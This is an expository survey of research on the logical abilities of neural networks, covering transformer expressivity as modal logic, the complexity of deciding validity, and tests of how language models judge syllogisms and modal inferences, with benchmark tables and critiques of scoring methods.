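Strict masking corresponds to an accessibility relation in which no position sees itself. Standard transformers let each position attend to itself, which makes the relation reflexive. Yang and colleagues showed that hard-attention transformers with this reflexive relation can't detect immediate repetition, so they can't distinguish "ab" from "aab". Suitable vectors encoding each position's place in the string can add abilities, such as recognising an even number of a's.

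Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover soft attention, which real transformers use to blend information from many positions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) does cover it, assuming the transformer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits. If such a transformer has strict masking and can attend to all earlier positions, it has the same expressive power as a weaker logic whose only modal operator is "at some earlier position". For example, it can recognise strings that begin with a, but not strings that end with a.

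Some transformers also use local attention, in which a position can attend only to the last few positions. Engineers introduced it to save computation, but it sometimes improved results too, which was puzzling because it seems only to remove information. Li and Cotterell proved that a window of one position adds the operator "at the previous position". A transformer with both kinds of attention therefore has two accessibility relations and can recognise strictly more than a transformer with either kind alone. A window of one is the best choice in theory, since a larger window doesn't show which of its positions came last.

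To test this, they trained transformers on strings of up to 40 tokens and evaluated them on strings of 41 to 500. The table shows the results for transformers without position vectors and with a local window of one token. "Yes" means that the best run made no errors at any length up to 500.

| Set of strings | Global attention only | Local attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a | Yes | No | Yes |
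| Ends with a | No | Yes | Yes |
| "ab" repeated | No | No | Yes |
| Brackets nested up to two deep | No | No | No |

All of these results match the theorems, including the last row, which even the combined logic can't define. Li and Cotterell also trained small language models on Wikipedia text, and the combination with a window of one predicted the next token best. They advise caution about that result because the models and dataset were small.

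### Checking one model is easier than proving validity

All of these theorems are about model checking, where the network's weights encode a formula and its input is a model. A person who reads "necessarily p, so necessarily necessarily p" has to judge whether the inference is valid, a different task in which the formulas are the input.

Validity is much harder. Schwarzentruber proves that deciding whether a formula is true somewhere in some model is PSPACE-complete for K, the modal logic with no frame conditions. A formula is valid if its negation is true nowhere, so validity in K is PSPACE-complete too. Richard Ladner proved the same for T and S4 in 1977. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes.

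This is difficult because short formulas can require very large models. A formula can require that a world see one world where p1 is true and one where it is false, that each of these see one world where p2 is true and one where it is false, and so on, with every world keeping the earlier values. Each new letter doubles the number of worlds. With 20 letters, a formula of a few thousand symbols is true only in models with more than a million worlds. A search can use little memory by exploring one branch at a time and discarding it afterwards, but it may take exponential time.

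In S5, where every world is accessible from every world, a formula that is true in some model is also true in one with roughly one world per modal operator. An invalid inference therefore has a small counterexample, which is quick to check. This makes validity in S5 coNP-complete, as it is in propositional logic. Syllogisms with two premises are far easier, because checking the 218 rooms described earlier settles any of them.

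The consequences for networks depend on the kind of network:

- A single transformer of the kind that Li and Cotterell describe can't decide validity for formulas of every length. It can't even check whether the brackets match, since two levels of nesting are already too much.
- A computer can simulate a network of polynomial size in polynomial time, if its weights have a reasonable number of digits. If one efficient program could produce such a network for every formula length, and the networks decided validity in K, then every problem in PSPACE would have a polynomial-time solution. That would contradict a standard conjecture. For S5 the same reasoning would contradict the conjecture that P and NP are different.
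- Writing out intermediate steps helps, but only up to a point. Yang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that transformers that take polynomially many steps before answering can solve exactly the problems that computers solve in polynomial time. Under the same conjectures, that isn't enough for K or S5.

Despite these limits, a network may still handle every formula up to a certain length, or most of the formulas that people write. The hardest cases are rare in practice, and the inference from □p to □□p, for example, has a counterexample with three worlds. The limits apply to every method of computation, so some formulas would also take a symbolic prover impossibly long. But a prover can keep searching and never return a wrong answer, while a network with a fixed number of steps has to answer when it reaches the last one.

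Verifying a network runs into the same difficulty as deciding validity. Since a network can encode any modal formula, deciding whether a network ever answers yes is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is true in some model. Schwarzentruber reports that this problem is PSPACE-complete for local networks in which each node adds up its neighbours' vectors and entries are clipped at 0 and 1. If entries are clipped only at 0, as in many real networks, the problem is harder still for directed graphs, and for undirected graphs no algorithm can solve it in every case.

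### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Barceló and colleagues also tested whether training finds the weights that their proofs show exist. They trained networks on 5,000 random graphs with nodes of five colours and tested them on 500 new graphs of similar size and 500 larger ones. In the first task, a node counted as positive if it was red and the graph contained a blue node anywhere.

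A network with a single readout layer scored 100% on every test set. Local networks can't compute this property in general. A seven-layer one scored 89% on line-shaped graphs, but always answering "no" would have scored about 80%, because only about 20% of the nodes were positive. The same network reached 96.5% on random graphs, probably because those graphs have short paths, so information from a blue node often arrives within seven steps.

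The second set of tasks had nested conditions. At depth 1, a node is positive if the number of blue nodes not connected to it lies within a certain range. At depth 2, a node is positive if the number of depth-1 positive nodes not connected to it lies within a certain range, and so on. About half the nodes were positive. The table shows the accuracy on new graphs of the same size as those in training.

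| Network | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 82.6% | 69.5% | 63.6% |
| Three layers, readout in the last only | 100% | 82.3% | 76.7% |
| Three layers, readout in each | 100% | 90.2% | 80.2% |

Barceló and colleagues proved that readout networks can compute all three properties exactly, but the trained networks misclassified one in five nodes at depth 3. On the larger graphs, the accuracy of the network with a readout in each layer fell to 74.8%, and adding layers made no significant difference. Barceló and colleagues also proved that, in theory, one readout at the end works as well as one in every layer. The proof uses prime numbers to encode each node's whole neighbourhood as one enormous number, an encoding that training is very unlikely to discover.

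The local networks' simplicity can outweigh the readout's greater power. On the task of labeling proteins from a real network of their interactions, the local network scored 97.5 out of 100 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, and the readout network scored 95.4.

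## Do language models judge syllogisms by their form or by their content?

Proofs about what a transformer can compute don't show what a language model learns from text. Language models learn to predict the next word, and most written arguments have true conclusions. A model could therefore accept an argument that robins have feathers without checking whether the premises support the conclusion, because its training text often mentions robins' feathers.

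### One form, three kinds of content

Researchers test this with a method from psychology, keeping an argument's form and changing its terms. The examples with ordinary words below come from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026), which also uses invented words such as "blargs".

| Conclusion | Valid form | Invalid form |
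|---|---|---|
| Believable | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers | All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers |
| Unbelievable | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects |
| Invented terms | All blargs are zimons; all glorps are blargs; so all glorps are zimons | All blargs are zimons; all glorps are zimons; so all glorps are blargs |

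Every argument in a column has the same correct answer. A model that judges only by whether the conclusion is true accepts the arguments about robins and roses and rejects the ones about whales and mice, so it gets two of the four right. Random guessing also gives 50%, but the model scores 100% where believability and validity agree and 0% where they conflict, while guessing scores about 50% in both cases.

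Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measure this difference in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. For valid arguments, they subtract a model's accuracy on unbelievable conclusions from its accuracy on believable ones. For invalid arguments, they do the reverse. The content effect is the average of the two results. It is 0 if content has no influence on the model's answers and 1 if content alone determines them.

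A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, such as "all mammals walk". Such arguments therefore also test whether a model can suppose something false for the sake of argument.

### Early models leaned on content

In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models, like people, show a content effect: they tended to judge an argument valid if its content was believable and invalid if it clashed with common sense, whatever its form, as Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) recount in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*. Risako Ando and colleagues then built NeuBAROCO, a set of syllogisms in English and Japanese, and found that models made two more errors that people make. They read "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A", and they favoured conclusions that sounded like the premises, such as a "some" conclusion after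 a "some" premise.

Eisape and colleagues gave the 64 premise pairs to Google's PaLM 2 models and compared their answers with people's. The larger models were right more often than both the smaller models and the people. But the order of the terms still affected their answers, and they confidently made some of the same mistakes as people.

In 2024, Leonardo Bertolazzi and two colleagues showed that language models preferred believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Worked examples in the prompt improved the models' accuracy on valid inferences. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a particular task, helped more, and fine-tuning on syllogisms about made-up words removed most of the biases.

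Abe and colleagues' own test included problems with neutral content, such as white balls in a bag. Without worked examples, Meta's Llama 3 70B got 61% of the problems right when the general premise agreed with common sense, 57% when it was neutral and 41% when it clashed. The clash lowered accuracy much more than agreement raised it. The models also often failed to answer that nothing follows, which was correct in half of the problems. GPT-4 gave that answer in 44% of the cases where it was correct, and GPT-3.5 in only 2%.

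### Reasoning before answering

These early tests mostly required an immediate answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) compared immediate answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning, on 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. They tested ten models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows the accuracy of two of the Alibaba models, in percent.

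| | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| **Content effect (0 to 1)** | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answers immediately, unbelievable conclusions lower its accuracy by 39 points on valid arguments, and believable conclusions lower it by 31 points on invalid ones, an average drop of 35 points. Reasoning before answering removes most of this effect in both models and helps most with valid arguments whose conclusions are false.

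Like Eisape and colleagues, Bertolazzi and colleagues assume that every term is non-empty. One of their valid examples is "all labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines". Modern logic doesn't make this assumption, so it treats both this syllogism and its unbelievable version, "all canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats", as invalid. A model that follows the modern convention can therefore score lower on accuracy, but this won't create a content effect if the model applies the convention consistently.

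### Fourteen models and a misleading measure

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. These were 40 originals, the same 40 with invented words, and both sets again with the premises swapped. Each model answered under four prompts and three randomness settings. The table gives the average accuracy of some of the models, in percent.

| Model | All items | Validity and believability agree | They conflict |
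|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7 | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 61.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 82.0 | 35.2 |

Poddar and colleagues describe some models' performance as perfect, and the best score is within half a point of perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same answer to the ordinary and invented versions of an argument 99% of the time.

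Most of the large apparent content effect in the weaker models, such as 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B, comes from how Poddar and colleagues sorted the items. They counted all the invented-word versions as unbelievable, so a valid argument about blargs counts as a conflict between validity and believability, and an invalid one counts as an agreement. Their totals imply that the agreement group has 18 valid and 64 invalid arguments, and the conflict group has 58 valid and 20 invalid ones. A model that ignored content and always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent content effect of 52 points.

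Llama 3.2 3B comes close to rejecting every argument, since it accepted only 16% of the valid ones. Its apparent bias was 47 points, but rejecting arguments this often regardless of content would have produced about 43, so only about 4 points are due to content. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, accepts most arguments. Without any content effect, it should have scored about 25 points worse on items whose validity and believability agree than on items where they conflict. The gap was only 14 points, so believability probably did help it.

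Their claim that the best models struggle with plausibility also fails, for a similar reason. They graded the same answers by whether each conclusion was believable, and the best models scored near 52%. But they had asked the models only whether the conclusion followed. Validity and believability agree in 82 of the 160 items, so a perfect judge of validity would score 51% on believability.

The prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking made no significant difference here, but it also required the model to respond with exactly one word, so a model that obeyed could not write out its reasoning. The finding therefore may not conflict with Bertolazzi and colleagues' result.

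Poddar and colleagues don't discuss empty terms, but they define "all S are P" to mean that the set S is contained in the set P. This is true when S is empty, so their definition implies the modern reading.

### Newer models changed their answer key

*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models assume that the things named in a syllogism exist. It tests models on the 24 traditionally valid forms, with 200 sets of terms in English and Chinese. In half of the sets, the subject of the conclusion doesn't exist. For example, if all hairy animals are mammals and all unicorns are hairy animals, does it follow that some unicorns are mammals? The answer is yes in traditional logic but no in modern logic, which doesn't assume that unicorns exist. Nine of the 24 forms, including this one, are valid only in traditional logic.

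The prompt included an instruction to consider whether the terms were empty before answering. The table, calculated from Zang and colleagues' scores, shows the share of the nine disputed forms that each model accepted in English.

| Model | Subject exists | Subject doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 47% | 51% |
| o3 (2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
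| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 28% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3% | 96% |

All of these models accepted at least 99% of the arguments in the 15 undisputed forms. OpenAI's models therefore changed conventions, rather than becoming better at recognising valid arguments, between GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4.1 was in between, accepting about half of the disputed arguments. Zang and colleagues describe the shift as progress towards rigour, and it is at least progress in consistency, because o3 and GPT-5 apply one standard almost without exception.

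The rule Gemini 3 Pro Preview used depended on content, which is hard to defend under either convention. It applied the modern rule to things that exist and the traditional rule to things that don't. The reverse would make more sense, since the traditional rule assumes that the things in question exist.

Training a model to reason at length changes its judgments more than prompting it to do so. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B accepted 71% of the disputed arguments about existing things when it answered directly, but 6% in its thinking mode, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt of ordinary models shifted their judgments only partly. Llama and Gemma models kept to the traditional reading at every size.

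A model could get a perfect score on this test without looking at how the terms are arranged. The nine disputed forms are exactly those that draw a "some" conclusion from two premises that both begin with "all" or "no", so the model could reject these and accept everything else. The test would not detect this shortcut because it includes none of the 232 forms that are invalid on both readings.

### A competition to separate form from content

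SemEval, a series of shared tests for language software, ran a competition on this problem in early 2026. Its arguments vary in wording as well as content, with premises such as "It is certain that no fish belong to the class of mammals." One part used English syllogisms, and others added irrelevant premises or translated the arguments into eleven more languages. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the data contain 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability.

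*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the organisers use the traditional convention. A system that judged syllogisms as GPT-5 does would therefore lose marks for rejecting arguments marked valid in the answer key, unless its prompt stated the convention.

In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) report that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, answering directly, got 98.4% of the English test right. They describe two arguments that it wrongly accepted, apparently because the conclusions were plausible, and two that it wrongly rejected because of wording such as "a number of". They then used the same model only to rewrite each argument in a standard form, such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." An ordinary program judged validity by looking the form up in a list of the 24 valid ones. This combination scored 100%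 with no content effect, so the model could evidently extract the form of every argument.

Kartáč and colleagues did something similar with a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B. They compared three arrangements on 500 training arguments. The competition measures the content effect on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges the English argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
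| The model translates it into logical formulas and judges those | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| The model translates it, and a theorem prover judges the formulas | 95.8% | 2.3 |

The small model was good at translating into formulas but bad at reasoning. Translation alone didn't remove the content effect, probably because the formulas still contained words, as in "electronicdevice(x)", whose meanings could influence the model but not the prover.

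Kartáč and colleagues examined the 21 of these 500 arguments on which the prover system was marked wrong. Ten were mistakes in the answer key, and nine involved ambiguities, such as whether "it is not true that any flower is a plant" means that no flowers are plants or only that some aren't. The other two were clear errors by the system.

Their analysis of the competition's scoring also matters for interpreting the results. The official content effect averages two accuracy gaps, one between believable and unbelievable arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments. A model that called everything valid would therefore get a content effect of 50 even though it ignored content. Chance also affects the measure, because the English test has only 191 arguments, or about 48 for each combination of validity and believability. An unbiased system that is right 98% of the time would get a content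 effect of about 2.3 just from where its few errors happened to fall. Since the ranking divides accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), this alone would cut its score from 98 to about 45.

Kartáč and colleagues simulated unbiased systems and found that only four submissions on the English test had a content effect beyond what chance would produce. The test was small, so small real effects could have gone undetected.

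Formal notation without a prover has helped less. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Google's Flan-T5 on logic problems written in English and in several symbolic notations. The larger model did best in plain English, with an F1 of 0.69 on the smaller of two problem sets. The "syllogisms" are mostly longer arguments with "if" or "or", and only 17 of the 1,204 problems in the larger set are categorical. The problems also don't come in believable and unbelievable versions, so they can't reveal a content effect.

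On that set, the smaller model improved from 0.13 in English to 0.35 in a notation of plus and minus signs, but 0.35 is about what guessing among three answers would give. The notation also loses information. For instance, one of the paper's examples translates "has flu" and "has influenza" into the same symbol. A related competition entry, *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), trained small models on a mixture of English and symbolic notation and scored 27.8 out of 100.

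### Inside a small language model

Test scores can't show how a model reaches its answers. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium that complete Barbara syllogisms. GPT-2 Medium is a 2019 transformer with 345 million weights, small by present standards and so easier to analyze. Each of its layers has several attention heads, which can each draw information from different earlier words.

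The model receives "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the researchers compare the scores it gives to C (correct) and B (the middle term). They change the second B to a letter that hasn't appeared, giving "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". The premises no longer connect, and the best continuation is B, which repeats the first premise.

To find the heads that respond to the repeated B, they use a technique called activation patching:

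1. Run the original text and record the output of every head.
2. Run the changed text and record how far the model now prefers B.
3. Run the changed text again, but replace one head's output with its output from step 1.
4. If the preference for C returns, that head carries information that depends on the two Bs matching.

In a second experiment they changed all the letters at once to find the heads that carry the identity of particular letters to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

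The mechanism corrects the model's own mistake. Some heads in the earlier layers detect that "A are" has appeared before and push the prediction towards whatever followed it, which was B. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. Information about this repetition collects at the position of C, where one head (number 10 in layer 11) lowers the score for B. Later heads copy C, along with the signal against B, to the final position, and the prediction changes from B to C.

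Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing attention heads' outputs with their averages, which removes information about the particular input. Removing the circuit's heads this way damaged performance, and keeping only those heads fully restored it. The circuit also worked when letters were replaced with numbers or "all ... are" with "each ... is". It is formal in the sense that it responds to whether two symbols match, not to what they mean.

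But it does not compute validity. A syllogism's conclusion never contains the middle term, so "drop the term that appears twice" gives the right final word in every valid syllogism. The rule also gives an answer when nothing follows. After "Some A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are", it would supply C, although the premises don't support that conclusion. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, and their prompt supplied all but the last word of the conclusion, so the model never had to decide whether anything followed.

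The model didn't apply even this rule everywhere. Of the 15 forms that are valid in modern logic, it was at least 60% accurate on four, including Barbara (67%), and the circuit was both necessary and sufficient for those four. On eight forms, it scored below the 50% expected from guessing between the two terms. It scored 24% or less on all four forms in figure 2, where the middle term ends both premises. This suggests that the model's tendency to repeat what has followed "are" often outweighs the correction.

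### Where belief gets in

When Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words, the circuit was still necessary. The circuit's heads alone recovered most of the performance on arguments with true premises, such as "all men are humans; all humans are mortal". They did not do so on arguments with false premises, such as "all pilots are people; all people are blond", so heads outside the circuit must also have affected the answer.

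A further test changed only the subject of the argument, for example from pilots to nurses, which should not affect the choice between "blond" and "people". When the terms were letters, the change made almost no difference on average. When they were words, the correct answer's lead over the middle term fell by 0.66, about three times its original size, though the drop varied widely between arguments. What the model had learned about particular words was affecting its choice.

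The same kind of suppression appeared in other models with enough weights, but larger GPT-2 models used more attention heads in more complicated ways. The table shows how accurately some other small models completed Barbara syllogisms.

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

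In the Qwen models, the suppression happens at the final position instead of at C. The smallest Pythia models had no stable mechanism. Retraining GPT-2 Medium on texts about critical thinking barely changed its circuit, so the mechanism apparently came from ordinary text.

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied the internal states of larger models just before the models answered. The state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged the states that led to the answer "valid" and subtracted the average of those that led to "invalid", which gives a direction for validity. They did the same for "true" and "false" in a separate task about single statements.

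The truth and validity directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). Directions for two unrelated judgments, such as whether a request is harmful, had similarities to the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13. In the later layers, adding or subtracting the truth direction reversed many of the models' verdicts on validity, and doing the same with the validity direction reversed verdicts on truth. Models and prompts with more similar directions also had larger content effects (p = 0.017).

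This is good evidence that the confusion happens inside the model and not only in the wording of the answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the confusion comes from the training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises. The text would then contain few examples with one property but not the other. They haven't tested this explanation.

The overlap can't be the only cause of the content effect, though, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the effect without significantly changing the overlap. Perhaps a written-out argument determines the model's answer before the two directions can affect it.

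The finding also suggests a way to reduce the content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the model's average internal state during truth judgments from its average state during validity judgments, then added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, while accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many errors, but they depended less on content. For Qwen3-14B they report a larger gain in accuracy, from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the second figure is identical to the model's score with step-by-step reasoning and may be a copying error. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) also found that changing internal states in this way reduces the content effect and improves accuracy.

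### Disturbed competence or imitation?

These results could mean that models can judge form but content sometimes interferes. They could also mean that models guess from content, and the guesses look logical because valid arguments usually have believable conclusions.

A model that only guessed from content would do no better than chance with invented words and would get every item wrong where believability and validity conflict. Even Qwen2.5-32B, answering immediately, got 61% of the valid and 68% of the invalid items right in such cases. GPT-OSS-20B got 98% of its conflict items right, many of them with invented words. Guessing from content can't explain these results, so the second reading is wrong for the strongest models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. It may still describe much of what the weakest models do, although some of those are mostly just biased toward one answer.

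The first reading fits the stronger models better, especially when they reason before answering. Content still has a small effect on some of them, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's treatment of unicorns shows that content can affect a judgment in ways that don't show up in an average score.

A language model can judge a syllogism by its form without reasoning logically. For example, it might drop the term that the premises share, or reject every "some" conclusion from two universal premises. Tests with invented words don't expose these shortcuts, because the shortcuts work equally well whatever the words mean. A model might also have memorized which of the 256 forms are valid, since many logic textbooks list them.

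One way to check is to test simpler inferences, since some syllogisms depend on steps such as turning "no artists are bakers" into "no bakers are artists". In *Immediate Inference*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested elementary operations on single categorical sentences and found that even leading models made systematic errors. The models handled "all", "some" and "not" inconsistently, sometimes following a sentence's structure and sometimes its surface pattern. A model that worked out each syllogism from the meanings of these words would be unlikely to make such mistakes.

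## Do language models follow the rules of a stated modal logic?

A language model could get every syllogism right by memorizing the valid forms. That is much harder in modal logic, because the same inference can be valid under one frame condition and invalid under another. For example, "Necessarily p, so necessarily necessarily p" is valid if accessibility is transitive, but not if it is only reflexive. A question that states the condition therefore tests whether a model can apply a rule it has just read, even when the inference looks familiar.

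### The same inference under two rules

Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, wrote pairs of problems with identical premises and conclusions but different rules about worlds. One pair asks about this inference:

- The signal is active and the alarm is sounding.
- So from any world that the current world sees, it is possible to reach one where the signal is active and the alarm is sounding.

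The inference is from p to □◇p. In one prompt, accessibility is reflexive and symmetric, so the conclusion follows, because the original world is accessible from every world it can access.

In the other prompt, accessibility is reflexive and transitive, and the conclusion no longer follows. In a counterexample with two worlds, w1 sees itself and w2, w2 sees only itself, and p is true at w1 but false at w2. This relation is reflexive and transitive, but w2 sees no world where p is true, so ◇p is false at w2 and □◇p is false at w1. We can think of w2 as a future in which someone has permanently switched off the signal.

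Other inferences, such as the one from □q to □□q, need transitivity instead. Andrieu and Sileo's counterexample for the symmetric case has the same three worlds in a row as the earlier one for T, except that neighbouring worlds are now accessible from each other.

Half of the pairs in their main test are about which objects exist at each world. For example, suppose every object now in a warehouse has a safety certificate at every accessible world. If no new objects can appear, it follows that every object in the warehouse at those worlds has a certificate. If new objects can appear but none can disappear, this doesn't follow, because a new object might lack a certificate.

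Two theorem provers, Vampire and Leo-III, supplied the correct answers. Both provers found a proof for 136 of the 160 valid items, and one prover did for the other 24. For every invalid item in the main test, a separate program also checked a counterexample with two or three worlds. Andrieu and Sileo never took a failed proof search as evidence that an inference was invalid.

### Most models did worse than guessing from the rule

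Andrieu and Sileo also built a wider set of 800 pairs, but most of them compare a logic with a stronger one, such as T with S4. Adding a frame condition can make an invalid inference valid but never the reverse, so the correct answer under the stronger condition is always "yes". A program that read only the condition and ignored the formula could get 63.5% of these pairs right.

The main test, a balanced core of 160 pairs, removes this clue because the correct answer under each rule is "yes" for half of the formulas and "no" for the other half. A pair counts as right only if both answers are right. A program that always said yes to symmetry and no to transitivity would get both answers right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the rest, so it would score 50%. Random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right. Models answered with only yes or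 no, except in the row marked "reasoning".

| Model | Symmetric or transitive | Objects can't disappear or can't appear | All 160 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.2 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.2 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 91.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 |

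Four of the five models answering directly did worse than a program that never read the formula. Claude Sonnet 5 may be better than its score suggests. It gave two usable answers in only 72.5% of the pairs, but got 89.7% of those right. The other pairs may have been harder, though.

The balanced core also revealed weaknesses that the wider set did not. Terra got 95% of the wider set's pairs about objects right, but only 46% of those in the core, where it had to distinguish a rule against objects appearing from a rule against objects disappearing.

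### How a score can fall far below chance

The two correct answers in a pair always differ, so a model that gives the same answer twice gets exactly one of them right. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same answer twice in almost every pair. Of the 400 accessibility pairs in the wider set, it got both answers right in 23 (5.8%), exactly one right in 368, and neither right in 9. About 52% of its individual answers were right, which is close to what coin flips would get, but coin flips would get more pairs right because they would give different answers half the time.

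Flash usually answered that an inference was valid. When accessibility was only reflexive, it was right about 98.8% of valid inferences and 3.1% of invalid ones. Sonnet, the best of the five models, had a similar problem when accessibility was reflexive and symmetric, scoring 93.8% on valid inferences and 22.5% on invalid ones.

A reasoner who silently assumed S5 would make the same mistakes, because S5 accessibility is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, which makes every accessibility formula in the study valid. But the models don't seem to assume S5 by default. Andrieu and Sileo removed the condition from the 400 accessibility pairs and asked each question in two opposite wordings, keeping only the cases where a model's two answers agreed. Flash was consistent in 172 cases, Pro in 212, and the other three models in 347 to 370. The consistent answers fitted K or T best, and most of the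 accessibility formulas are invalid in both.

The models tended to reject an inference when no rule was given and to accept it when one was. Perhaps any stated rule, whatever its content, leads them to accept the conclusion, but the study doesn't test this. Part of the difference comes from the method, because a model that answered yes to both wordings would drop out of the comparison.

Rewording the rule didn't solve the problem. In a trial with 50 pairs, Terra scored 38% when the prompt named the properties ("reflexive", "transitive"), 6% when it explained what they mean, and 44% when it used a formal notation for theorem provers. GPT-4.1 scored 4%, 10% and 0%.

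The study has no human comparison, and most people with no training in logic would probably find these questions hard too.

### "Must" and "might" in ordinary English

Ordinary speakers use modal words without stating any rules for them, and experts disagree about some inferences with these words. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) tested 29 models on inferences with "if", "must" and "might".

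Some of their patterns are plainly invalid. For example, if the keys must be upstairs or downstairs, it doesn't follow that they must be upstairs or must be downstairs. In one possible world they are upstairs and in another downstairs, so neither place is certain. Almost all the models accepted this inference, including those that did best overall.

Other patterns are disputed:

- Fido is inside, or else he must be in the garden.
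- It isn't true that he must be in the garden.
- So he is inside.

Suppose we know that Fido is in one of the two places, but not which. The first premise sounds right, because if he isn't inside, he must be in the garden. The second is also right, because he might be inside. Yet we can't conclude that he is inside, so the inference seems invalid.

The argument is valid in standard modal logic because it has the form "A or B; not B; so A", which is valid whatever A and B are. A defender of standard logic can reply that the first premise, read literally, is false if Fido is in the garden and we don't know it, because he isn't inside and it isn't certain that he is in the garden. On this view, we know only that he must be inside or in the garden, and the conclusion doesn't follow from that. The dispute is about what the first premise means.

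Holliday and colleagues don't take a side, and their most damaging result holds whichever side is right. They replaced the second premise with "Fido might not be in the garden". The models generally agreed that "might not" and "not must" are equivalent, but many accepted the inference with "not must" and rejected it with "might not". GPT-4 did this even after reasoning step by step. Leading models often gave inconsistent answers even when asked the questions in a single conversation, and their answers depended on the order of the questions. The models may have recognised the surface pattern "A or B; not B", which appears only in the "not must" version.

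### A lean towards yes or no

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) added "probably" to the vocabulary. Its 14,320 prompts cover thirteen patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. One invalid pattern goes from "Savir will probably be at the party" and "Ashwin will probably be at the party" to "Savir and Ashwin will probably both be at the party." If each has a 60% chance of coming, independently of the other, the chance that both come is only 36%.

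They tested 29 models, turning off step-by-step reasoning where possible. Each question had a positive version ("Is it true that ...?") and a negative one ("Is it false that ...?"), so the correct answer for the same inference was yes in one version and no in the other. They measured each model's accuracy separately on the yes questions and the no questions and reported the lower of the two, which they call the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0, and random guessing gets about 0.5.

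Only nine models scored above 0.5, and the best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. The smallest Qwen3 model answered 54.8% of all questions correctly, but on the positive questions it accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and rejected only 3% of the invalid ones. Its floor was 0.095. Eleven models had floors below 0.3, some because they tended to answer yes and others because they tended to answer no.

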